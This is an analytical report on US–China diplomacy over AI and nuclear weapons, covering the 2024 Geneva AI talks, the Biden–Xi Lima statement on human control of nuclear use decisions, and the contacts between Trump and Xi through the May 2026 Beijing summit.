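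Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Han that Beijing likewise wanted to look responsible and hoped to gain insight and influence. He did not expect a serious discussion of military AI. He said Chinese experts favoured keeping humans in the loop for nuclear weapons, but their leaders found the topic "politically unappealing". Xiao and Zhu also predicted that military questions would probably stay off the agenda, whereas Brookings had urged the governments to discuss unintended escalation, cyberattacks on infrastructure and deepfakes.

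### The Geneva meeting, 14 May 2024

Mid-level officials led both delegations. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the US team, drawn from the White House and the Departments of State and Commerce. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. He brought officials from the ministries of science and industry, the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) had reported that the planning commission was expected to share the lead, but the Chinese readout names Yang as the only Chinese chair. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

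The governments published separate accounts afterwards. The table compares the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) with the English version of China's account, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), a CGTN report on the Chinese government's website.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
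| What AI should be | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "beneficial, safe and fair" |
| Complaint | misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" |
| International rules | global consensus on safe AI | a framework with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Future contact | keep lines of communication open | carry out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco |
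| Military or nuclear AI | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Date for a second round | none | none |

Each government left the other's complaint out of its own account. Newsday noted that Watson did not explain what she meant by misuse. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, took it to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Watson may also have meant military use, because an American official had told reporters before the meeting that China's use of AI in its armed forces and security services undermined the security of the United States and its allies. China's complaint was about American limits on its access to advanced technology. The English version on the Chinese government's site uses the word "repression", which is harsher than "restrictions and pressure" in the Geopolitechs translation.

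### Why the mismatch mattered

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) later attributed the poor result to who attended and what they wanted. On its account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. The participant lists suggest a less sharp contrast, since several of the Chinese bodies deal with technology and a diplomat co-led the American team. The difference is clearer in China's choice of lead department. Geopolitechs points out that China chose the department for North America over the Foreign Ministry's arms control department. Yang's department manages relations with the United States as a whole, and American technology limits were a major grievance in that relationship.

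That left the two sides very little to bargain over. The Chinese delegation wanted a change of policy that American officials had publicly ruled out four days earlier. The Americans wanted to discuss how advanced AI systems could fail or do harm, which might have required Chinese officials to reveal weaknesses to a rival that was limiting China's access to chips. Without defence officials, neither delegation was well placed to discuss how its armed forces used AI in missile warning or command, the uses that matter most for crisis stability.

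The officials' rank was probably also a problem. Before Woodside, a senior White House official said Xi had gathered so much power that lower-level diplomacy often achieved little (Radio Free Asia, *Xi and Biden reinstate direct military talks*).

Center blames Beijing's choices. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he called his Chinese counterparts "professional and courteous" but said they had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" and had not taken the risks seriously. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who now directs Brookings' China centre, puts more weight on poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he described the meeting as "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome.

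Hass's explanation fits the evidence somewhat better, because the two governments had described the task differently since Woodside. Center was also judging a meeting he had helped to lead. But both explanations could be true, since nobody had narrowed the mandate beforehand and Chinese officials could exploit its vagueness. Center thinks China has since become more open about AI risk, partly because it now has several capable models and feels more confident. If so, Chinese officials in 2024 may have seen American talk of safety as an attempt to keep China behind.

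### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments cooperated more easily at the UN General Assembly in New York. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI. The United States had drafted it, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. The United States also co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July.

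The American resolution promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase that the American delegation repeated in Geneva. The Chinese resolution called for a "non-discriminatory" environment, as Project Syndicate noted, a word that also fits Beijing's complaint about technology restrictions. Washington could accept the Chinese resolution without changing any policy because General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Neither resolution dealt with weapons, so neither reduced the risk of a military crisis.

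### No second round

Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press after the Geneva talks that "the real verdict" would depend on whether they continued. In August 2024 Wang Yi met Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, near Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) says they agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024) says they discussed next steps on AI safety and risk but does not mention another round.

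No second round took place before January 2025. In September 2026, Xiao wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the Geneva meeting was still the last official dialogue on AI, and Hass likewise says the Biden administration tried only once. It is unclear which government dropped the plan. The approaching American election gave both a reason to wait, and China had suspended separate consultations on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

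The Geneva talks therefore failed Toner's test. Project Syndicate called them "lip service to dialogue", and the Carnegie Endowment judged in 2026 that they "failed to deliver meaningful progress". The talks gave the two governments no shared definition, contact point or rule for officials to use in a crisis.

The case for holding the meeting rests on smaller gains. Manoj Harjani argued in the RSIS commentary a week later that meeting at all set a precedent at a tense time. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that AI safety talks can give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Geneva can only have provided a little of this, but the Americans did learn which Chinese bodies claimed a role in AI and that Beijing would raise technology restrictions even in a meeting about safety. Hass concluded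 from the failure that diplomats should agree on the agenda and on what they expect to achieve before the delegations meet.

These gains probably justified the meeting, because it required little and neither side gave anything up. But the gains did not depend on discussing nuclear weapons, which Harjani thought should come next. Biden and Xi discussed that subject themselves in Lima in November 2024, without waiting for another round of AI talks.

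## The Lima statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had declined to say so until then, and four months earlier it had suspended arms control talks with the United States. The agreement is a single sentence, which each government published in its own readout.

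### The earlier American, British and French commitments

The idea came from the United States, where the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in January 2021 that the main nuclear powers declare that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The commission also wanted the United States to discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with Russia and China, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

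Three governments made such commitments in 2022. In June Britain promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI. In August Britain, France and the United States told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that humans would stay involved in, and in control of, "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. In October Biden's Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy, promised a human "in the loop" for the same actions, whether the decision was to start or end nuclear use.

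This formula is broad because it covers both "informing and executing" a decision. Informing includes the warnings and advice a president receives beforehand, and executing includes sending the order to launch crews. The word "critical" narrows the promise, because each government can decide for itself which actions are critical.

Jake Sullivan raised the idea in June 2023 when he offered China nuclear talks. He suggested an agreement to give notice of missile tests and a rule requiring "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons", as the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported.

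### The arms control talks of November 2023 and their suspension

American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit, for their first talks on nuclear arms control in nearly five years. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, led the American side, and Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) reports that the Americans asked China to be more open about its growing arsenal and to discuss practical ways to reduce risks. *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) lists mostly international treaties and export controls, and urges both countries to respect each other's "sovereignty, security and development interests". Neither government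 mentioned AI. A senior American official told Reuters the next day, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them".

At Woodside the presidents agreed to continue consultations on arms control but did not set up formal talks on AI in nuclear command. Sullivan would instead keep discussing that subject with Wang Yi, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* notes, citing The New York Times.

After the November meeting, Washington proposed better crisis communications, notice before test launches of strategic ballistic missiles, and steps to lower tensions in space. A State Department spokesperson said that by 1 May 2024 China had declined a second meeting and given no substantive reply (Hammer, 2024, *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*). Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu said that the United States should "stop its megaphone diplomacy" and that the countries with the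 largest arsenals should cut them first. China had given much the same answer in 2020.

On 17 July the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" on a new round of nuclear talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages that Washington had approved since the November meeting: $300 million of military electronics and support in December, $75 million more in February, $300 million of aircraft parts on 5 June, and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions on 18 June. The State Department replied that linking the two issues "undermines strategic stability".

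China clearly linked the talks to the arms sales, but the sales probably don't explain the whole decision. China had already turned down a second meeting by 1 May, before the June packages, which made up almost two-thirds of the total value. Beijing may have had little interest in talks centred on its own secrecy, and the sales gave it a public reason to stop them.

China also suspended only some of its talks with the United States. The two militaries discussed crisis communications in late October 2024 and safety at sea in early November. In a briefing before the Lima meeting, American officials said that each side had that year, for the first time, notified the other of an intercontinental missile launch (The American Presidency Project, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the President's Meeting*, 2024). The United States had asked for such notices in the talks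 that China broke off. China gave notice of its September test but did not agree to a rule requiring notice of future launches.

### The American request and the Seoul summit

On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva meeting on AI, the State Department official Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he said, as quoted in Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. His request was narrower than the 2022 formula because he spoke only of who makes the decision, not of the information behind it. That summer the White House disclosed that China had refused to make such a commitment, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Experts had told the outlet that China had signalled support at the UN for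 human control of powerful weapons but avoided direct official statements about it.

China had another chance in September, at a summit in Seoul on the responsible use of military AI. The summit produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the 2022 formula on informing and executing nuclear decisions almost word for word. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI in the Military*, 61 of the 96 countries that attended endorsed the document and about 30, including China, did not. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* notes that China had endorsed a more modest "call to action" at the first such summit, in The Hague in 2023. The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

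The Blueprint covered military AI in general, and China may have objected to a part that did not concern nuclear weapons, though some headlines treated its stance as a refusal to keep AI away from them. Beijing did not give a reason. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), Mao listed the principles the Chinese delegation had presented in Seoul, beginning with "a prudent and responsible attitude", but did not mention the Blueprint or nuclear weapons. The White House's account of an earlier Chinese refusal is better evidence that Beijing was reluctant about the nuclear promise itself, though it comes from only one side.

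### The text agreed in Lima

American officials had been preparing for the Lima meeting since Sullivan's visit to Beijing in late August. Three days beforehand, they told reporters to expect few results and did not mention a statement on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi met for about 90 minutes at Xi's hotel during a summit of Pacific economies.

China published two accounts the next day. The first was the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' formal readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A few hours later, a ministry spokesperson issued a longer account, which Macau Post Daily carried as *Chinese FM spokesperson elaborates on Xi, Biden meeting in Lima* (2024). The table compares both with the White House readout.

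| | American readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", introduced by "affirmed" | the same words, introduced by "stressed" | the same words, introduced by "affirmed" |
| AI risk and safety | need to address AI risks and improve safety | not mentioned | need to deal with AI risks and make AI safer |
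| Military AI | develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | not mentioned | adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The English wording of the nuclear clause is therefore the same in all three, apart from the verb that introduces it. Even that difference disappears in the Chinese original of the formal readout, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, because it has no separate word for "stressed". In one sentence, the presidents affirm that the two countries need to strengthen cooperation on AI and should keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The Chinese has "should" where the English has "the need to". The Chinese sentence could also be read to mean that the two countries should uphold a decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons. But the ministry's English translation matches the American text, so it is hard to argue that the two governments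 agreed to different things.

China's formal readout includes a promise about nuclear weapons but doesn't mention AI risk, safety or other military uses. Beijing did acknowledge these subjects publicly in its spokesperson's account, but gave them less prominence, as it had after Woodside.

China may have contributed the sentence on military AI. Mao had used the phrase "prudent and responsible" to describe China's own principles after Seoul. The sentence on nuclear weapons met an American request, so the drafters may have paired the two to give each government some of its own language. Neither government has published an account of the negotiation.

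### Why China agreed

Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan how China came to change its position after Seoul. He referred them to Beijing and added, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024) reported that the Chinese Foreign Ministry did not immediately answer a request for comment.

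China may have agreed in Lima because the wording there asked for less than the Blueprint. It covered the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information that leads to that decision, so China did not have to accept any limit on AI in the early-warning system it is still building. But this cannot be the full explanation, because Dean had also asked only about the decision, and China had not agreed then.

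The setting had changed as well. Dean wanted China to copy a declaration that three Western governments had already made, and in Seoul China would have been one signatory among dozens. In Lima, Xi could make the statement jointly with an American president, as an equal, without reopening the arms control talks his government had suspended. The meeting was also his last with Biden as president, and agreeing to one sentence was an easy way to show the next administration that China would still cooperate. This seems the more likely explanation, though it rests on timing and wording, not on Chinese testimony.

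### What the sentence covers

The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention early warning, the choice of targets, or software that advises commanders. It also leaves out the steps that follow a decision, such as transmitting the order, which the 2022 formula covers. The US Congress addressed that stage separately in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which says AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

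The statement also does not cover conventional weapons. An autonomous weapon could attack a satellite that carries both conventional and nuclear communications without either government breaking its word. Acton feared that this kind of attack might start a nuclear war by accident.

"Maintain" implies that humans already have control, so neither country had to change anything. The presidents did not define "human control," which could mean that a person gives the order, or that a person understands the situation and has a real chance to refuse. They also did not say which person they meant, so an order from a junior officer would satisfy the wording as well as an order from a president.

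The clause does not mention AI either, although all three accounts place it among sentences about AI. Read literally, it would also rule out a much simpler machine that launched missiles whenever a sensor detected an explosion. Xinhua's short news item *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added an explicit contrast with AI in the phrase "human control, instead of AI".

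The presidents did not set up further talks to settle these questions or a way to check whether either side kept the promise. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear powers still had not agreed on definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations.

### A launch order based on an AI assessment

Suppose an American president learns during a crisis that missiles may be on their way. Software has combined satellite and radar data, estimated a 95% chance that the attack is real, and ranked the possible responses. The first warheads could land in eight minutes, and no analyst has had time to examine the data independently. The president asks one question, is told that the system has performed well in tests, and approves the top-ranked response.

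If human control means that a person must give the order, the president has kept the promise made in Lima, because a human made the decision and could have refused. This reading follows the text closely and fits Xinhua's description, which contrasts a human decision with one made by AI.

If human control means that a person must be able to judge whether the order is justified, the president probably broke the commitment. The president had only one number and no independent way to test it. Refusing was possible, but it meant rejecting the only available assessment with a few minutes left. The sentence needs this second reading to prevent wars that begin with a false alarm, but Biden and Xi did not include it in the statement.

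The first reading is the safer guide to what the two governments agreed. The same launch would be much harder to defend under the broader American policy of 2022, which requires a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the decision, because no human had checked the warning. The president could violate American policy while keeping the promise to Xi. China had made no equivalent promise about warnings, so a Chinese leader in the same position would have had only the Lima sentence to keep.

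Suppose instead that the software launches the missiles automatically unless the president stops it within eight minutes. Specialists call this having a human "on the loop", because the person can interrupt the machine but does not have to approve its actions. If the president froze or the line failed, the missiles would launch without any human having decided to use them. That is very hard to reconcile with the Lima text, although a lawyer might argue that a veto is a form of control.

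A standing order is a harder case. A president could decide in quiet times that the missiles should launch whenever the software detects an attack. A human would have made the decision, but perhaps months earlier and without knowing the circumstances. The word "maintain" suggests that human control should last until the weapons are used, so a standing order probably breaks the promise too. However, the presidents did not say when a human has to decide.

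### What the statement was worth

Sullivan called the sentence the first such statement by the two countries and a basis for more work on nuclear risk and AI safety. He did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, but he described a long-term risk if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field.

Nover (2024) went further in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, calling the agreement "a big victory" for Biden. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), by analysts at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, judged the results of US–China talks on AI modest overall and the Lima statement the most significant advance. It described the statement as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of "nuclear weapons systems". That is more than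 the presidents promised, because a weapons system includes sensors, communications and guidance as well as the decision to fire.

An obvious objection to the statement is that it required neither side to give anything up. Human control was already American policy, and a month before Lima, Biden had also signed a national security memorandum that, as Nover describes it, barred the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures. China kept most of its warheads in storage, so it had little use for a machine that could launch them in minutes. By Sullivan's own account, neither government was about to give AI control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

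Defenders of the statement reply that China had not previously affirmed human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, acknowledged that the statement may sound like "low-hanging fruit", as Joe Wang had described it before the Woodside summit. But it still took another year after Woodside to obtain, and in that time China declined one American request and did not sign the Seoul document.

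The reply shows that the sentence was hard to get, but not that it changed anything. China may have withheld it only because Washington wanted it. Even if the promise requires nothing of China now, it could become a constraint later. If China moves towards launching its missiles on warning, as the Pentagon expects, its leaders will have much less time to decide and more reason to automate. An automatic launch system would then contradict something Xi personally affirmed, and Chinese officials who opposed it could cite his words. The statement would matter most in that situation, although Xi could still ignore it.

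The Lima statement could reassure a government that feared its rival might build a fully automatic launch system. It did less to reduce the nuclear dangers that existed in 2024, because it could not make a false alarm less likely or give a president more time to recognise one.

### Xi's message to the next administration

Donald Trump had won the presidential election eleven days before the Lima meeting and would take office nine weeks after it. During the previous change of president, in 2020–21, Chinese officials had feared an American attack and Milley had made his calls. Sullivan said that in Lima Biden emphasised that the two militaries should keep talking "through this transition period and beyond".

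Xi used his opening remarks, with reporters in the room, to address Trump's team. He said China was "ready to work with the new U.S. administration" to keep in contact, cooperate more and handle disputes, according to the transcript in Biden's *Remarks in a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China* (2024). He also said he wanted a "steady transition", though the Chinese readout used the word "smooth". Sullivan denied that Biden had carried private messages between Xi and Trump.

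The offer came with conditions. In China's readout, Xi lists four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political path and system, and its right to development. Xi had already set them out to Biden in Bali in 2022, according to the spokesperson. By repeating them in Lima, he told the next administration that they would apply to it too.

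Xi called these red lines "the most important guardrails and safety nets" for the relationship. In their briefing before the meeting, Biden's officials had presented open lines of communication, especially between the militaries, as the way to keep competition from turning into conflict. For Xi, safety depended first on the United States respecting China's core interests, and only then on talks. His government had acted on the same view in July, when it suspended the arms control talks because of a dispute over Taiwan.

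The fourth red line, China's right to development, also affected AI, because Beijing regards American limits on advanced chips as an attack on that right. In Lima Xi again criticised the policy, which American officials call "small yard, high fence". Sullivan said Biden's team would urge its successors to keep it. The two governments agreed on one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons, but their main dispute over AI had not changed since Geneva.

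A reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not," he answered. The incoming administration would make its own decisions. Biden and Xi had left it very little to implement, since their sentence did not schedule another meeting or assign a task to any official.

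## From Biden to Trump: January 2025 to the Beijing summit of May 2026

When Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, he was free to drop everything Biden had discussed with Xi. He kept talking to Xi, mostly about trade, and the two militaries stayed in touch, but the nuclear consultations did not resume. The presidents did not agree to restart government talks on AI until they met in Beijing in May 2026, and neither government mentioned the agreement in its main written accounts of the summit.

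| Biden-era strand | Position at the end of May 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | lapsed, then agreed again in principle | a Chinese spokesman's answer on 19 May 2026 |
| Lima statement | neither repeated nor withdrawn | absent from both sides' written accounts of the Beijing summit |
| Nuclear consultations | not resumed | Trump raised "denuclearization" but claimed no commitment |
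| Military contacts | continued | meetings in 2025; Xi's call in Beijing to use the channels better |
| Senior advisers' channel | continued with a new American side | Wang Yi's account of May 2026 |

### Calls and channels during the tariff crisis

In Lima, Xi had offered to keep in contact with the new administration. He and Trump spoke by telephone on 17 January 2025, three days before the inauguration. According to China's account, they agreed to set up a channel for strategic communication. Trump's post about the call listed trade, fentanyl and TikTok. Neither account mentioned AI or nuclear weapons.

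Within three months the two countries were in a trade war. By mid-April Trump had raised his new tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China had responded with 125% tariffs on American goods and restricted exports of several rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and weapons. Negotiators arranged a truce in May, and the presidents spoke on 5 June and 19 September. In October, weeks before the two presidents were due to meet, China widened its export controls and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

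Trump and Xi kept talking. Wang Yi counted five calls, two meetings and many letters between them from Trump's return to office to May 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). Beijing had protested in 2022 and 2023 by refusing to talk, but in 2025 it could protest with economic weapons instead, and it kept the leaders' calls going.

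Sullivan's channel to Wang also survived, though with different people and apparently a different agenda. Trump's first national security adviser, Mike Waltz, left the post in May 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who as a senator had urged Biden to dismiss Milley, took it on as a second job and met Wang in Kuala Lumpur that July. Wang later said this "political and diplomatic channel" had stayed active. A second channel, between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, handled the trade war. Neither pair is publicly known to have discussed AI in nuclear command, as Sullivan and Wang had after Woodside.

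Officers from the two militaries met in Shanghai under the 1998 maritime agreement in early April 2025, the same week Trump announced his broadest tariffs. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not speak to his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, until September, more than seven months after taking office. They met in Kuala Lumpur at the end of October, after which Hegseth announced that they had agreed to set up military channels for defusing incidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* singles out Hegseth as an advocate of more robust communication with China's armed forces. These contacts are only weak evidence that Beijing would answer after a collision, because no such emergency tested them.

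### Busan, 30 October 2025

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, for their first in-person talks since 2019. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the result as a trade deal in which China would stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, effectively lift its rare earth controls and end its retaliation against American chipmakers. On the flight home, Trump called the decisions "outstanding", according to the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2025).

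China's account was also mainly about the economy. Mo and Zhang's *Xi, Trump chart course for Sino-US ties* (2025) quotes a Foreign Ministry release in which the presidents agree to enhance cooperation "in economic, trade, energy and other fields". MLex's *Xi, Trump agree to deepen economic ties, advance trade consensus* (2025) summarises the official Chinese account as promising more exchanges in areas such as AI and anti-money laundering, which put AI among the routine subjects for possible cooperation. AI Safety in China, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, reports in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risk between Geneva in May 2024 and the Beijing summit two years later.

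Nuclear weapons came up in Busan because Trump announced on social media just before the meeting that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions, which the United States had not carried out since 1992, or flights of missiles without warheads. China's Foreign Ministry urged Washington to keep to the moratorium on explosions. Three days later the American energy secretary said the tests then planned would not involve a nuclear explosion. China had suspended the only US–China consultation on nuclear arms, where its officials could have asked what Trump meant.

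### Laws, plans and a vote at the United Nations

While the AI dialogue was dormant, each country set its own policy. Biden signed the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 on 23 December 2024, five weeks after the Lima meeting, so its clause on "positive human actions" was already law when Trump took office. In the same act, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the checks that confirm an order is genuine. These provisions are a statement of policy with no penalty, and they do not expressly cover the warnings a president receives before deciding. Still, a president needs Congress to change the statute, whereas he could drop the Lima sentence by no longer mentioning it.

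The two governments published AI plans three days apart in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan*, released by the Trump administration on 23 July, aimed to win the AI race. It called for building data centres faster, exporting more American AI, expanding the armed forces' use of AI and countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI. It also proposed testing advanced models for national security risks, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The plan treated nuclear weapons as something AI might help an enemy build, and left the use of AI in America's own nuclear command to other policies.

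Premier Li Qiang presented China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in Shanghai on 26 July and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. The plan gives the United Nations the leading role and offers help to developing countries, much like the Chinese resolution of 2024. By July 2026 China had AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Each government was seeking other countries' support for its own approach, and neither plan proposed a way for the two to handle an AI incident during a military crisis.

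On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. More than 110 countries voted for it, but the United States voted against it and China did not support it.

Both governments had affirmed a year earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the vote is not evidence that either wanted a machine to launch them. But the resolution also covered the systems that inform and transmit that decision, and China had promised nothing about those. It would also have made nuclear command a matter for an assembly in which countries without nuclear weapons have a large majority. The United States had made broader promises than China, but on its own terms and with partners it had chosen. Both governments probably wanted to keep the subject among the nuclear powers.

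### The end of New START and the call for "denuclearization"

From his first week back in office, Trump spoke of cutting nuclear arsenals together with Russia and China. In August 2025 China's Foreign Ministry called three-way disarmament talks neither reasonable nor realistic because China has far fewer weapons than the other two, the same reason it had given in 2020. Russia was more interested in New START, its existing treaty with the United States. In September Vladimir Putin offered to respect the treaty's limits for a year after it expired. Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea, but he did not follow up with an agreement.

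New START, the last legal limit on American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead of an extension. New START had never bound China, but its expiry weakened Washington's case for limits on China's weapons, since Washington no longer accepted any itself.

American officials said they were still trying. On 29 April Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that the United States had given Russia and China "detailed proposals" on openness, risk reduction and nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) adds that diplomatic sources could not confirm that anyone had delivered a written proposal.

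Putin visited China in May, days after Trump had left. According to the Asia Society's *China 5*, he and Xi jointly called the United States "irresponsible" for letting New START expire and condemned Trump's planned missile shield, the Golden Dome, as a threat to global stability. The shield matters for crisis stability because, even if it could not stop a full Russian or Chinese attack, it might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. That gives a government that fears such a strike another reason to launch early.

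### The Beijing summit, 13–15 May 2026

Trump's visit to China in May 2026 was the first by an American president since his own in 2017. According to Wang Yi, Trump and Xi spent nearly nine hours together. The table compares the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, with three Chinese accounts: the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) of 14 May; its readout of the next day's smaller meeting, *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026); and Wang's briefing.

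| | American fact sheet | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship | "constructive relationship of strategic stability", based on "fairness and reciprocity" | the same formula, divided into four kinds of stability |
| AI | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| American and Chinese nuclear weapons | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Military channels | not mentioned | both sides should make better use of them |
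| Taiwan | not mentioned | the most important issue; mishandling it could lead to conflict |
| Iran's nuclear programme | agreement that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon | support for negotiation |

The formula is China's, and Xi divides it into four parts: "positive" stability, in which the two countries mainly cooperate; "healthy" stability, in which they keep competition within limits; "constant" stability, in which they can manage their differences; and "lasting" stability, in which both can expect peace. Wang said that in return, both sides must respect each other's political systems, core interests and right to development. These conditions are close to the red lines Xi had listed for Biden in Lima, but China now ties them to a phrase that an American president has accepted.

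China's phrase has a much broader meaning than the nuclear term it is based on. Davenport observes that it concerns politics and economics as much as military power, and none of its four parts refers to weapons. Only the last part is close to crisis stability, and it states a hope for peace but includes no rule for keeping it.

Opinions differ on whether accepting the phrase hurt Washington. The Union of Concerned Scientists finds it promising that both sides agreed to it. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity": Washington could advertise deals and Beijing a doctrine. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, is more worried. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan, a Decent Peace at the Trump-Xi Summit* quotes his view that Xi wants to "lock in" a favourable truce that outlasts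 Trump, and that Beijing could then describe American efforts to deter a conflict as a breach of it. Xi's timetable fits that reading, because he said the formula would guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Still, the White House never endorsed the four parts or Wang's conditions, so a later administration could say that Washington had agreed only to the phrase, not to China's explanation of it.

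The two governments remained far apart on Taiwan, the most likely cause of a war. Xi asked Trump whether the United States would defend the island. "I said, I don't talk about that," Trump told reporters on the flight home, according to the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). He also acknowledged discussing arms sales to Taiwan "in great detail" with Xi, although Ronald Reagan had assured Taiwan in 1982 that Washington would not consult Beijing about them. He told Fox News that he was holding back a package worth about $14 billion, which needed his signature, and called it "a very good negotiating chip". China had suspended nuclear talks in 2024 because of such sales. Trump was now making the sales depend on China's behaviour, but he did not publicly ask China to resume the nuclear talks in exchange.

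### What the presidents said about nuclear weapons

A reporter on the plane reminded Trump that he had promised in January to bring up the growth of China's arsenal. Trump answered that "denuclearization" had come up and that he had received "a very positive response". When pressed on whether Xi had committed to anything, he said, "I don't want to say anybody committed". He rejected the suggestion that he wanted to extend New START with China included, and said he wanted reductions that also involved Russia.

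China did not even confirm that the conversation took place. Wang's briefing covers Iran's nuclear programme but not China's weapons, and the American fact sheet mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran and North Korea. The only evidence that the two presidents discussed their own arsenals is one man's account, given a few hours later and without detail. Trump may well have raised the subject, since he had spoken of it for more than a year. But nothing in either government's record suggests that China's position had changed or that its officials would return to the consultations they left in 2024.

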